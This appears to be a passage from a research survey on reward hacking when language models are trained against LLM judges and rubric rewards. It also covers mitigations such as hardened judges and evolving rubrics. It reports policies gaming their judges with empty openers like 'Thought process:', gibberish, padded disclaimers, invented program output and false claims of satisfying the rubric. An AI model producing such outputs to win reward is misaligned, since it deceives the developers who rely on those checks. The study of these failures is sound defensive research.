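| Running the tests | 0.900 | 0.884 |

The policy trained with the smaller judge peaked at step 39, then got worse while its reward kept rising. The policy trained with the larger judge was still improving well past step 100 and finished close to the one trained on real test results. Both judges accepted more than 90% of true passes, so the smaller judge's weakness was approving code that fails.

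In the same study, random errors did much less damage. Each time a group of answers was judged, the researchers inverted all of its verdicts with a fixed probability. The best score averaged 0.880 at a probability of 0.3, where $J$ is 0.4, and 0.817 at a probability of 0.4, which is still far above the score from training against the 4-billion-parameter judge. A policy can't learn to cause these inversions. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that whether the policy can exploit an error affects the outcome more than how often the error occurs.

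Plesner and colleagues note that they did only one run with each judge and that each judge graded only its own policy's programs, so the smaller judge's lower precision could partly be a result of its policy's decline. It is also unclear from the surviving records whether both runs handled badly formatted answers in the same way. The difference of 0.167 between the best scores is large compared with the variation between repeated runs in the rest of the study, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but any of several differences between the judges could have caused it.

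### A judge that matched the answer key

Judges do not always fail. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) trained a policy with 1.7 billion parameters on competition maths, using a judge about fifteen times its size. The judge, a product of the researchers' company FuturixAI, reads the problem and the solution and returns a probability that the final answer is correct, without writing any text. The researchers averaged this probability over both orders of the answer options, then adjusted it using 1,024 labelled answers from other models so that about 80% of the answers scored at 0.8 should be correct.

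After 100 steps, the policy's accuracy on a standard test had risen from 72.2% to 76.8%. Training on the answer key gave 76.9%, and training on random rewards gave a rise of 0.65 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The gap between the judge's scores and the truth stayed stable throughout. The judge graded 25,600 answers, more than twice as many as Wang's judges had graded by step 150, when most had been thoroughly fooled. The difference is therefore unlikely to be due to too few answers, though this run also used a lower learning rate and a small KL penalty.

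The judge was less accurate on hard problems. When the researchers trained only on problems that the policy usually failed, the judge gave answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were. The policy still improved to 74.1%, compared with 75.3% when trained with the answer key. That difference is within the noise, but this kind of overrating could grow in a longer run. Kenton and colleagues suspect that strong optimization will find flaws in any fixed judge, however intelligent, unless something in the training prevents it. A hundred steps of training are too few to refute this, but they do show that a good judge can deliver nearly all the available improvement before any hacking becomes visible.

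### The judge's ability or its distance from the policy

Weaker judges led to worse hacking in all of these comparisons, but the comparisons don't show whether hacking depends on the gap between judge and policy or only on how well the judge can tell right answers from wrong ones. Kenton and colleagues describe the first possibility when they write that the problem "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy". In that case, a judge that works today will fail once policies become stronger than it, and developers must keep upgrading judges to stop hacking from getting worse. A sufficiently accurate judge could continue to supervise better policies if only its accuracy matters.

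Swapping in a weaker judge can't settle this, because it lowers the judge's ability and its lead over the policy at the same time. The weakened judge in the debate experiments and the two judges in the coding experiment both have this problem. (The 4-billion-parameter judge was smaller than its policy and the 30-billion one larger, so both views predict the result.) Wang designed the twelve pairs to pull the two apart, by finding pairs in which the stronger judge had the smaller lead. The measure of the lead is

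$$\text{gap} = \text{logit}(\text{judge's AUC}) - \text{logit}(\text{policy's accuracy})$$

where $\text{logit}(x) = \log\frac{x}{1-x}$ stretches out differences near 0 and 1. Before running the 3B judge, Wang picked out two comparisons.

| Comparison | Policy | Judge | Gap | Onset | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | 2.40 | 17 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | 1.49 | 45 | 0.41 |
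| 2 | 0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.76 | 14 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.99 | 23 | 0.65 |

In both comparisons, the policy fooled the judge with the larger lead sooner and more completely. If the gap governed hacking, that judge should have taken at least as long to hack as the other. In the first comparison, hacking came 2.6 times as early, or 3.5 times as early at the stricter threshold of $h = 0.5$ that Wang had fixed in advance. The judge with the larger lead was still hacked first when KL divergence, rather than training steps, was used to measure how far each policy had moved.

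The judge's size affected when hacking began much more than the policy's size did. Replacing the 3B judge with the 7B one delayed onset from step 17 to 49 for the smaller policy and from 23 to 45 for the larger. Replacing the smaller policy with the larger under the same judge had a smaller and inconsistent effect, moving onset from step 17 to 23 with the 3B judge and from 49 to 45 with the 7B one. The earlier comparisons each changed the policy as well as the judge, and a weaker policy might hack sooner because it has less to gain from honest work, but these results make that unlikely to be the whole explanation.

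Wang computed Spearman correlations, which compare rankings and run from −1 to 1, across all twelve pairs. The plateau's correlation with the judge's AUC is −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14), so more accurate judges tended to be fooled less completely. Its correlation with the gap is −0.30, with an interval that includes zero. For onset, the correlations are 0.51 with AUC and 0.15 with the gap, and neither is clearly different from zero.

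These figures suggest that the judge's own ability is the better explanation, but twelve pairs are not enough to establish this. For a given policy, the second term in the formula is constant, so ranking judges by the gap is the same as ranking them by AUC. The two explanations therefore make different predictions only across policies, and Wang has only two. The interval for the difference between the plateau correlations runs from −0.95 to 0.00, and it should be wider because it treats pairs that share a judge or a policy as independent.

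The experiments also barely test the case that worries Kenton and colleagues, because in eleven of the twelve pairs the judge was at least as large as the policy. In the other pair, Qwen3-0.6B judged the 1.5B policy, but it solved nearly as many of the problems (58.5% against 61%). Onset came at step 18 with this judge and at step 17 with the larger Qwen2.5-1.5B judge, which had a similar AUC. Both judges were almost completely fooled by the end, so the smaller one could not do visibly worse. Wang had stated before the run that this pair could not decide the question.

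Neither view explains the differences between families. Among the judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the smaller policy's plateau was 0.37 with Qwen, 0.67 with Llama and 0.85 with OLMo. AUC ranks these three judges correctly, but not the full set. On the larger policy's answers, Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-3B had almost the same AUC, 0.702 and 0.697, yet hacking began at step 18 with Qwen3-0.6B and plateaued at 0.98, while with Llama-3.2-3B it began at step 34 and plateaued at 0.80. Two judges can make the same number of mistakes on ordinary answers while one makes mistakes that are easier to learn. Lyu and colleagues therefore treat the danger as a property of the judge and policy together, because an error matters if the judge accepts it and the policy tends to produce it.

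Zhou reports a result that the gap view doesn't explain well. In the self-judging experiment, the judge could solve about 93% of the relevant problems when allowed to reason, while the policy it was judging solved 21% in its restricted format. Despite this gap, the judge accepted most of the wrong answers. Its false-positive rate was still 72% when it was instructed to recompute the solution before giving a verdict. The rate fell to 1.2% when the judge had to commit to its own answer before using the policy's, and accepted only an exact match.

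There is a simple reason why committing first works. If the judge's answer doesn't depend on the policy's, it accepts a wrong answer only by making the same mistake independently, so

$$\text{FPR} \le 1 - \text{judge's own accuracy}$$

where the accuracy is for the problems that the policy gets wrong. For this model the limit was about 7%. In Zhou's runs with this version as the training reward, the false-positive rate stayed at zero. The protection is only as good as the judge's ability to solve the problems, and it requires answers that a judge can compare exactly, so it would not carry over to an essay. And here the gap would come back in. As a policy moves on to problems that its judge can't solve, the limit rises towards 100%, and the judge increasingly rejects correct answers as well.

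The disagreement may therefore come partly from two different kinds of judging. A judge that assesses how convincing a solution looks can fail even if it is far more capable than the policy. If the judge works out the answer itself, its reliability depends on whether it can solve the problems the policy is learning to solve. An experimenter could test this by training a series of policies against one fixed judge in each mode, with the policies ranging from well below the judge's ability to well above it.

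## Experiments with rubric rewards checked by stronger judges

A rubric splits the grading of medical advice or a scientific explanation into many small questions, and even a weak judge might answer most of them correctly. Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI tested this in work presented at ICML 2026. They trained policies on the verdicts of a weak judge and a strong one, then had a panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) grade the answers. This let them distinguish cases where the judge credits a criterion that the answer doesn't meet from cases where the answer meets the criteria and is still bad.

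The main policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained in separate runs for medicine and science. The prompts and rubrics came from RubricHub, a large collection of machine-generated rubrics. All four main runs used GRPO with 16 answers per prompt, a KL penalty of 0.01 and about 475 steps. The reward came from the rubric formula given earlier.

The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel's majority on about 80% of criteria, and the strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92%. The weak judge's errors were mostly in giving credit where none was due. In science, it wrongly gave credit on 19.8% of all criteria and wrongly withheld it on 4.4%. Even narrow criteria can be hard to judge. Gupta and Joshi cite a test of 18 judges on the harder half of a set of disputed criteria, where balanced accuracy (the average of a judge's accuracy on met and unmet criteria) ranged from 56% to 85%, compared with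 50% for guessing.

Mahmoud and colleagues also compared the graders with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each field. Every panel member scored between 79 and 82 out of 100 on macro-F1, an accuracy score used here to measure agreement with the experts. The strong judge scored 80 in both fields, and the weak judge scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. By this measure the strong judge was as good as the panel, so some of its disagreements with the panel may be the panel's mistakes. However, the expert labels covered different rubrics and older models' answers, so they are better evidence of the panel's general competence than of the accuracy of its verdicts in these runs.

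### The exploitation rate

Mahmoud and colleagues track the judge's errors with an exploitation rate. They take the criteria that the training judge newly credits over a stretch of training and calculate the share that all three panel models reject.

| Criterion | Judge, earlier | Judge, later | Panel models accepting it later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the temperature that counts as a fever | met | met | 3 |
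| Recommends fluids | met | met | 3 |
| Warns against aspirin | not met | met | 3 |
| Advises against heavy blankets | not met | met | 1 |
| Lists three warning signs and explains each | not met | met | 0 |
| Says that a fever before three months of age needs urgent care | not met | met | 0 |
| Gives the paracetamol dose by body weight | not met | met | 0 |

The reward rises from 2/7, or 0.29, to 1. The judge newly credits five criteria, and the whole panel rejects three of them, so the exploitation rate is 3/5, or 60%. The advice about blankets doesn't count as exploited, because one panel model accepts it. A majority vote of the panel would give the later answer 3/7, or 0.43.

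Under the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% during training on medical prompts and from 63% to 75% on science prompts. Late in the medical run, therefore, the policy had not satisfied about two-thirds of the criteria it seemed to have just learned to satisfy. The rate showed no such rise under the strong judge.

The exploitation rate can rise even if the policy isn't getting better at fooling the judge. If the judge gives false credit at a steady pace while real improvements run out, false credits become a larger share of the new credits. The rate is therefore most informative alongside the panel's own score, which shows whether the answers are still improving.

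Larger policies also exploited the weak judge. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run under that judge with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, and the exploitation rate again started near 39% and climbed by about 25 percentage points. The panel gave the larger policies higher scores, but the weak judge's rewards for all three sizes ended at similar levels, so the reward did not reflect a real difference in quality.

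### Which curve flattened first

The table tracks the two medical runs. The panel's score is for the policy trained with the weak judge. HealthBench is a public benchmark of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and here GPT-4.1 graded 1,000 of its examples.

| Step | Panel's score, weak judge's policy | HealthBench, weak judge's policy | HealthBench, strong judge's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
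| 0 | 0.246 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 100 | 0.332 | 0.255 | 0.266 |
| 200 | 0.365 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 250 | 0.379 | 0.291 | 0.307 |
| 350 | 0.379 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.360 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

The policy trained with the weak judge peaked on HealthBench at step 200 and then lost part of its gain. Mahmoud and colleagues put the loss at a quarter of the gain, though their scores work out to about a fifth. The policy trained with the strong judge peaked at step 350 and kept nearly all of its gain.

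The weak judge's reward kept rising until about the last checkpoint, while the panel's flattened early. This complicates the idea that a weak judge's reward saturates early. A developer who waited for that reward to level off would have trained about 200 steps past the best policy. A rubric may slow saturation by splitting the reward across many criteria. In Wang's maths experiments, one convincing wrong answer earned nearly the full reward, whereas a policy that fools a rubric judge on one criterion gains only that criterion's weight.

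Rubric rewards can still reach their ceiling. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a newer policy, Qwen3-8B, with the same weak judge, and the reward on medical training prompts averaged 98% between steps 400 and 600. The weak judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also graded answers to unseen prompts from the hard portion of HealthBench. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the weak judge's rose to 72%. On science prompts, the stronger judge's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak. So in both studies quality peaked well before training ended, and only the later behaviour of the reward differed.

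*OPD Before RL* (2026) describes another run close to its ceiling. By step 600, all eight answers to a prompt earned full credit in 41.2% of groups, so the rubric score could not distinguish between answers within those groups. The policy's answers increasingly included statements that they satisfied the rubric, even when they lacked the derivation or explanation that the prompt called for.

The plateau in the panel's score did not mean that the policy was incapable of more. When Mahmoud and colleagues put the criteria into the instructions, even the untrained model scored 0.75 with the panel, about twice the best score in the table. During training the policy never saw the rubric and had to learn what kinds of content tend to earn credit. (The researchers also propose a diagnostic that compares the model's probabilities with and without the rubric, the self-internalization gap.)

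### How judges gave credit wrongly

Mahmoud and colleagues had one model explain in a sentence why the judge gave each false credit, and another sort the explanations into types. Three types recurred, and the last three criteria in the fever example illustrate them.

- *Partial satisfaction.* The criterion has several parts and the answer meets only some. The answer lists three warning signs but explains one.
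- *Treating implied content as stated.* The answer says that fevers in very young babies can be serious, and the judge infers the advice to seek urgent care.
- *Imprecise matching.* The answer says that the paracetamol dose depends on the child's age. The judge accepts this as a dose by body weight because the topic is the same.

The judge marked partially satisfied criteria as met even though the grading instructions told it to do so only when every part of a criterion was satisfied.

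Both judges made a similar mix of errors, but the strong judge made them less often. This fits the finding that a better judge reduces exploitation without ending it. Wang and colleagues object that this analysis overlooks what makes a judge vulnerable, and they planted known biases in rubric judges to study that directly.

### When the rubric leaves faults out

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu et al., 2025) gives an example of a rubric with a gap. A user asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric awards nine points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. Two answers mention this, but one adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, while the other adds an unneeded remark about solubility in acid. Even a judge that applies the rubric without error gives both answers full marks.

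Mahmoud and colleagues looked for the effect of such gaps in the medical run with the strong judge. The three panel models compared the trained model's answers with the starting model's on 500 prompts, once with the rubric and once without it. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts with the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% without it. The same three models graded both times, so a better grader can't explain the reversal.

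The rubric-free judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

| Quality | Starting model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The proposed explanation is that the rubrics mostly reward answers for what they include. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 12,956 criteria by what the judge had to check. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria about the absence of errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6%. Listing the facts a good answer should contain is much easier than listing every way an answer could mislead or ramble.

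The policy changed accordingly during training. It satisfied 42.5% of the presence criteria, up from 27.6%, while its rate on the absence criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The rate of safety disclaimers rose from 25.6% to 60.4%, and the average answer grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

The longer answers also contained more false statements. Across answers to the same prompt at different stages of training, satisfying presence criteria correlated with both the number of factual claims (0.44) and the number of incorrect claims (0.20). The correlation with the share of claims that were wrong was close to zero, which suggests that the policy made more errors mainly because it made more claims.

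A stronger judge helped here too. In the medical runs, overall quality fell by 2.26 points under the weak judge and 0.95 under the strong one. In the science runs, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. But even the best of the four policies, trained on science with the strong judge, won only 37.6% of rubric-free comparisons with its starting model.

These comparisons probably overstate the harm somewhat, because the "rubric-free" judges did have instructions about what to value. They were instructed to treat conciseness as one of five qualities, count false claims, and score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. Those standards are sensible for medical advice, but they penalize the style that training had produced. The policy also did less badly on HealthBench prompts, where its overall rating fell by only 0.24 points.

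Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that they ran each configuration once, that the panel may share weaknesses with the judges it checks, and that their analysis of the rubrics is correlational. Showing that missing penalties cause the decline would require adding the penalties and training again. Incomplete rubrics are not always so harmful. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which reversing the criteria cut a policy's score from 23.4 to 2.9, while leaving criteria out lowered it gradually.

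### Adding up the criteria

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) instead attributes much of the same reversal to the weighted sum, which lets a policy make up for missing an essential criterion by meeting several easy, less important ones. In the fever example, an answer that meets every criterion except the one about urgent care still scores 6/7, or 0.86.

The alternative is to put related criteria into groups and give credit for a group only if the answer meets all of them. With $q_i = 1$ when the answer complies with criterion $i$ and 0 otherwise, group $k$ earns

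$$\tilde{s}_k = \prod_{i \in I_k} q_i$$

multiplied by the combined weight of its criteria. If the urgent-care criterion shares a group with the warning signs and the fever temperature, missing it costs all three, and the score drops to 4/7, or 0.57. A criterion is then worth little while the rest of its group is unmet, and worth the whole group's weight when it is the last piece missing.

The researchers first edited an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases to see how different edits changed the ordinary summed reward. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

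They then trained Qwen3-4B with different ways of combining the criteria. Coverage in the table is the HealthBench score under each prompt's own rubric. Appropriateness is the score on separate physician-written criteria not used in training, such as whether a referral to emergency care is clear and not buried in text.

| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
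| Sum of criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Sum of criteria, answers 42% shorter | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with failure conditions | 35.0 | 36.8 |

With the summed reward, coverage rose and appropriateness fell by more than half. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the trained policy replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the loss, while shortening the answers recovered almost none. Each figure is an average over three training runs, so the larger differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

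These results show that the way the criteria are combined matters, but they don't rule out gaps in the rubric as an explanation. Every version still ended at least 17 points below the starting model on appropriateness, and no training criterion penalised burying the referral, which is a gap however the criteria are combined. A summed reward seems to increase the reward for exploiting such gaps. Fine-tuning on example answers from the same data, without reinforcement learning, gave an appropriateness of 66.3 and a HealthBench score of about 35, both at least as good as the results from every rubric reward. Outside medicine, the 4-billion-parameter model fine-tuned this way scored higher on a dialogue benchmark than it did with any rubric reward, but lost five points on a set of difficult science questions.

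The same experiments show that a rubric-free verdict on whether training helped can depend on which model is the judge. In science, GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 90% of comparisons and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 1%. In medicine, both judges preferred the untrained model, one in 66% of comparisons and the other in 94%. In creative writing, both nearly always preferred the trained one. Mahmoud and colleagues' result is more convincing because their three judges agreed.

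### Changing the rubric during training

A fixed rubric rewards the same shortcut at every step. To disrupt this, Yang and colleagues remove a random 30 to 50% of the criteria from each reward, redrawing at every step. They score all answers to a prompt with the same reduced rubric, so GRPO can still compare them.

On average, randomly removing criteria only shrinks the score differences between answers, and GRPO's normalization cancels the shrinkage. But removal also adds noise, and the amount depends on how an answer's lead is spread across criteria. If one answer leads another by four points and each criterion is dropped with probability one half, the expected lead falls to two points. The standard deviation of the lead is two points if it comes from a single four-point criterion, but one point if it comes from four one-point criteria. Learning should therefore be less steady for a trick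 that satisfies one criterion than for a broad improvement. Yang and colleagues treat this as the intuition behind the method, not as an established mechanism.

Between steps 400 and 600, the stronger judge's scores in medicine averaged 30.1% with half the criteria dropped and 28.2% without dropout. In science, the averages were 57.4% and 50.4%. Peak scores were about the same with and without dropout, so the benefit came from a smaller decline afterwards. In science, the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak with dropout, compared with 21.5 without it. When Yang and colleagues extended the runs to two full epochs, the advantage persisted in both fields, which suggests that dropout reduces hacking rather than merely postponing it. The method requires no extra judge calls.

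Other researchers add criteria as the policy changes. Rezaei and colleagues had a language model compare the current policy's answers with those of an earlier version and turn the differences into new criteria. Added to human-written rubrics, these criteria raised the win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general instructions, from 46.4% to 55.0%. After a correction for answer length, the win rate rose from 28.0% to 30.4%, so much of the apparent gain may reflect longer answers.

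New criteria can also penalise a specific hack. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to search for sources and write research reports. During training, a language model read batches of the policy's reports and wrote criteria for new strengths and faults. One criterion penalised reports that copied their sources word for word to improve their citation scores. The system discarded criteria on which all the reports scored the same and kept those on which scores varied most. The model scored up to two points higher with evolving rubrics than with fixed ones, and the gap widened with training.

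Keeping the criteria with the widest spread in scores restores a learning signal, but it could concentrate the reward on the criteria the policy is learning to game. Yang and colleagues tested a related method that gives such criteria more weight in a fixed rubric. In medicine, the stronger judge's scores averaged 27.0% with this method and 28.2% with ordinary training. The two results are compatible if a wide spread helps only while someone keeps replacing the criteria the policy has learned to exploit.

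Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chasing the Tail* that overoptimization comes mainly from errors at the top of the scale, where a judge must tell excellent answers from very good ones. In *CARE*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) apply this idea throughout training. At each step, a judge compares the policy's highest-scoring answer with a reference answer by GPT-4.1. If the policy's answer exploits a criterion, the judge rewrites the criterion or adds a prohibition, and breaking a prohibition cuts the whole reward to zero. Otherwise, the judge turns the most important difference between the two answers into a sharper criterion.

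In one case, a user wanted a script for a sports broadcast, but the rubric required only "a script", and the policy wrote a Python program. Comparison with the reference revealed the exploit, and the revised rubric ruled out programming scripts.

Li and colleagues measured how often Gemini 3 Pro preferred the policy's answers to GPT-4.1's. With fixed rubrics, the win rate peaked near step 100 and then declined. With evolving rubrics, it kept rising to step 300, reaching 47% for a 7-billion-parameter policy. The training reward dipped during this rise as the criteria became stricter, so a falling reward under changing rubrics needn't mean the policy is getting worse.

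The judge needed a reference answer to identify hacking reliably. Human reviewers agreed with 99% of its decisions when it had one and 67% when it did not. In the same study, Rezaei and colleagues' method, which uses no reference answer, did worse than fixed rubrics on some tests. On InfoBench, which tests how well models follow detailed instructions, one policy scored 80.4 with that method, 83.3 with fixed rubrics and 86.7 with reference-based rubrics.

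Most of these methods need a capable model to write criteria or reference answers, which shifts part of the work from the judge to the rubric's author. *DR Tulu* is a partial exception. Shao and colleagues replaced both GPT-4.1, which wrote the criteria, and GPT-4.1-mini, which judged the reports, with Qwen3-8B, the same model the policy started from. After 1,000 steps, the policy averaged 58.3 across four benchmarks, compared with 59.6 with the GPT models and 53.9 before reinforcement learning. The criteria drew on web search results and comparisons between several reports, so the small model had information that the policy lacked when writing each report. No run combined the small judge with fixed rubrics, so it's unclear how much of this success came from updating the criteria.

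## Experiments on which of a judge's flaws get exploited

A judge's overall error rate doesn't show whether training will go wrong, because reinforcement learning can reinforce only what the policy writes. Suppose a judge accepts a certain phrase as the solution to 90% of maths problems, but the policy writes it only once in 100,000 answers. In a run of 76,800 graded answers, the phrase would be rewarded 0.7 times on average, so it would probably never spread. Now suppose the judge accepts another phrase only 20% of the time, but 5% of the policy's answers consist of it. That phrase would be rewarded about 2.6 times in the first step of 256 answers, and each reward would make it more common, even though a test of the judge alone would rank it as less dangerous than the first.

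### Collapse onto empty answers

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, describe a training run in which the policy stopped solving problems. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compared each answer with a reference answer. The policy learned to write only the opening of a solution, such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the judge accepted this as correct. The policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and its KL divergence rose sharply. Gupta and Joshi report that 94% of the outputs had become "Thought Process:".

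Zhao and colleagues tested how common the flaw was by submitting ten such strings, including a blank space and a colon, as answers to problems from five datasets. They also measured each judge's agreement with people on ordinary answers, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Judge | Empty answers accepted | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 0.81 |
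| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 0.80 |

The 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge agreed with people more often than the 7-billion one, but it accepted empty answers five times as often. Asking the judges to reason first and vote over five attempts lowered the larger judge's acceptance rate for empty answers to 51% but raised the smaller one's to 40%. Showing the larger judge only the answer and the reference, without the question, cut its rate on school maths problems from 88% to zero. Omitting the question works less well outside maths, where a judge often needs it to interpret the answer.

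Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, saw a similar collapse while trying to improve a judge. Their reward came from a program that compares final answers, plus a small language model that rechecked the answers the program rejected. The recheck recovered correct answers in unusual formats. With an off-the-shelf 1.5-billion-parameter model doing the rechecking, the policy's best average on maths benchmarks was 57.3%, compared with 55.0% for the program alone.

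The researchers then fine-tuned the small model to judge better. Among the answers the program had rejected, the fine-tuned model accepted 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were correct, up from 68%. But around iteration 450 of training against this better judge, the reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's assessment of the same policy fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or with long stretches of gibberish.

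The original model had similar flaws. Huang and colleagues tested both versions on 471 problems with 13 kinds of bad answer. The original accepted answers made only of symbols 24% of the time, and the fine-tuned version 30%. The original did worse on gibberish, accepting it 21% of the time compared with 11% for the fine-tuned version. Yet the policy never exploited the original. The researchers suggest that their policies weren't strong enough to find its flaws, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the same starting policy found the fine-tuned judge's flaws without help.

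A third judge, xVerify, gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning. It accepted almost none of the bad answers, and in training its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's on average. Huang and colleagues think written reasoning gives an answer more opportunity to influence the judge. The judges also differed in size and training data, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

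### Hardening a judge

One remedy is to train the judge on answers that fool it. Zhao and colleagues took the first sentence from each of 20,000 model-written solutions, labelled these sentences as incorrect answers, and added them to 160,000 ordinary examples. A 7-billion-parameter judge trained on the mixture accepted the ten test strings 0.1% of the time, although none of them were in its training data. It agreed with people as often as GPT-4o did.

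Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, ran a harder test than trying ten known strings. They searched automatically for short, fairly natural strings that make a judge accept an answer, then tried the resulting collections on six general-purpose judges and four datasets. In 22 of the 24 combinations, at least one string in the collection fooled the judge on more than 90% of the problems when it replaced the whole answer. The strings worked less often when added to the end of a real but wrong solution, which is closer to what a policy might write. In that case, judges from the Qwen and Gemma families accepted at most 23% of the answers, and two judges based on Llama accepted 28% and 58%.

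The researchers then fine-tuned judges to reject such strings. For Omni-Judge, one of the Llama-based judges, training on examples that covered nine kinds of string equally cut the false-positive rate on strings found with other model families from 30% to 10%. When the examples followed the collection's natural mix, in which two kinds dominated, the rate was 32%. The researchers later found nearly 4,000 new strings, on which the more robust version still had a false-positive rate of about 12%.

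Li and colleagues tested the effect of hardening by training a half-billion-parameter policy on competition maths against a 30-billion-parameter Qwen judge. With the ordinary judge, five of ten runs collapsed, meaning that the judge rewarded at least 200 wrong answers out of 8,000. None of the ten runs with the hardened judge collapsed. On school maths, three of ten runs collapsed before hardening and none after it. Most of the wrong answers that the ordinary judge rewarded were empty.

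The five runs that collapsed had the same judge, starting policy and settings as the five that didn't. They differed only in their random seeds, so chance affects whether a policy finds a flaw in time.

Training against two other judges went the opposite way from what the string tests suggested. Omni-Judge had wrongly accepted the strings on nearly every maths problem, but the small policy never found them, and training didn't collapse even without hardening. General-Verifier had rejected almost all of the strings, but all five runs against it collapsed. In those runs, the policy wrote solutions that broke off before giving an answer, and the judge made up an answer while grading and then accepted it.

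### Planted errors in arithmetic

After these collapses, researchers had to work out which flaw was responsible. Egashira and colleagues avoided this in their decimal-arithmetic runs by adding one known error at a time to the exact checker. The table shows the share of new problems that two models solved after training.

| Error added to the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
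| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common maths format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The researchers sort the results into delay, plateau and collapse. Random errors mostly delayed learning, though when the checker rejected half of OLMo's correct answers, the model was still well behind at the end. Rejecting a common format did little lasting harm because the models stopped using it. Even rejecting every correct answer in English only caused a longer delay. Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo inserted repetitive English words that confused the language detector.

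The checker accepted both trigger words every time, but they had very different effects. Policies rewarded for "Certainly" put it at the start of an otherwise normal solution, which was usually right. Their accuracy stopped rising because almost every answer now earned the reward. Policies rewarded for "python" switched to a different way of answering, in which they wrote a short program and invented its output, and this led to wrong answers.

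To measure this, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a trigger $t$:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{i \in S_t} A^*_i$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of answers containing the trigger, and $A^*_i$ is the advantage that answer $i$ would have under the exact checker. In a group of eight answers with four correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 0.94 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.94. If the trigger appears in two correct answers and one wrong one, $C$ is 0.94/3, or about 0.31. A positive $C$ means that answers with the trigger tend to be better than average.

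They then ran 51 experiments with OLMo, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Four of them show the pattern.

| Phrase | Share of answers before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

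"Reason step by" and "let me verify" were about equally associated with wrong answers, but "reason step by" was twice as common at the start of training. The policy exploited that phrase by repeating the instructions instead of answering. With "let me verify", the policy abandoned the phrase before it could spread and learned almost as well as it did with an exact checker. "Add the first" was as rare as "let me verify", but it tended to appear in correct solutions, so it spread along with them and caused learning to plateau.

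The same flaw can ruin one policy and have no effect on another. When the researchers started from an instruction-tuned model that never wrote "python", the flaw had no effect. It also had no effect when the checker accepted "python" answers only half the time. Correct answers always earned the reward, so once accuracy had risen, "python" answers probably earned less on average than genuine attempts. At an 80% acceptance rate, training was much slower, but neither model fully collapsed.

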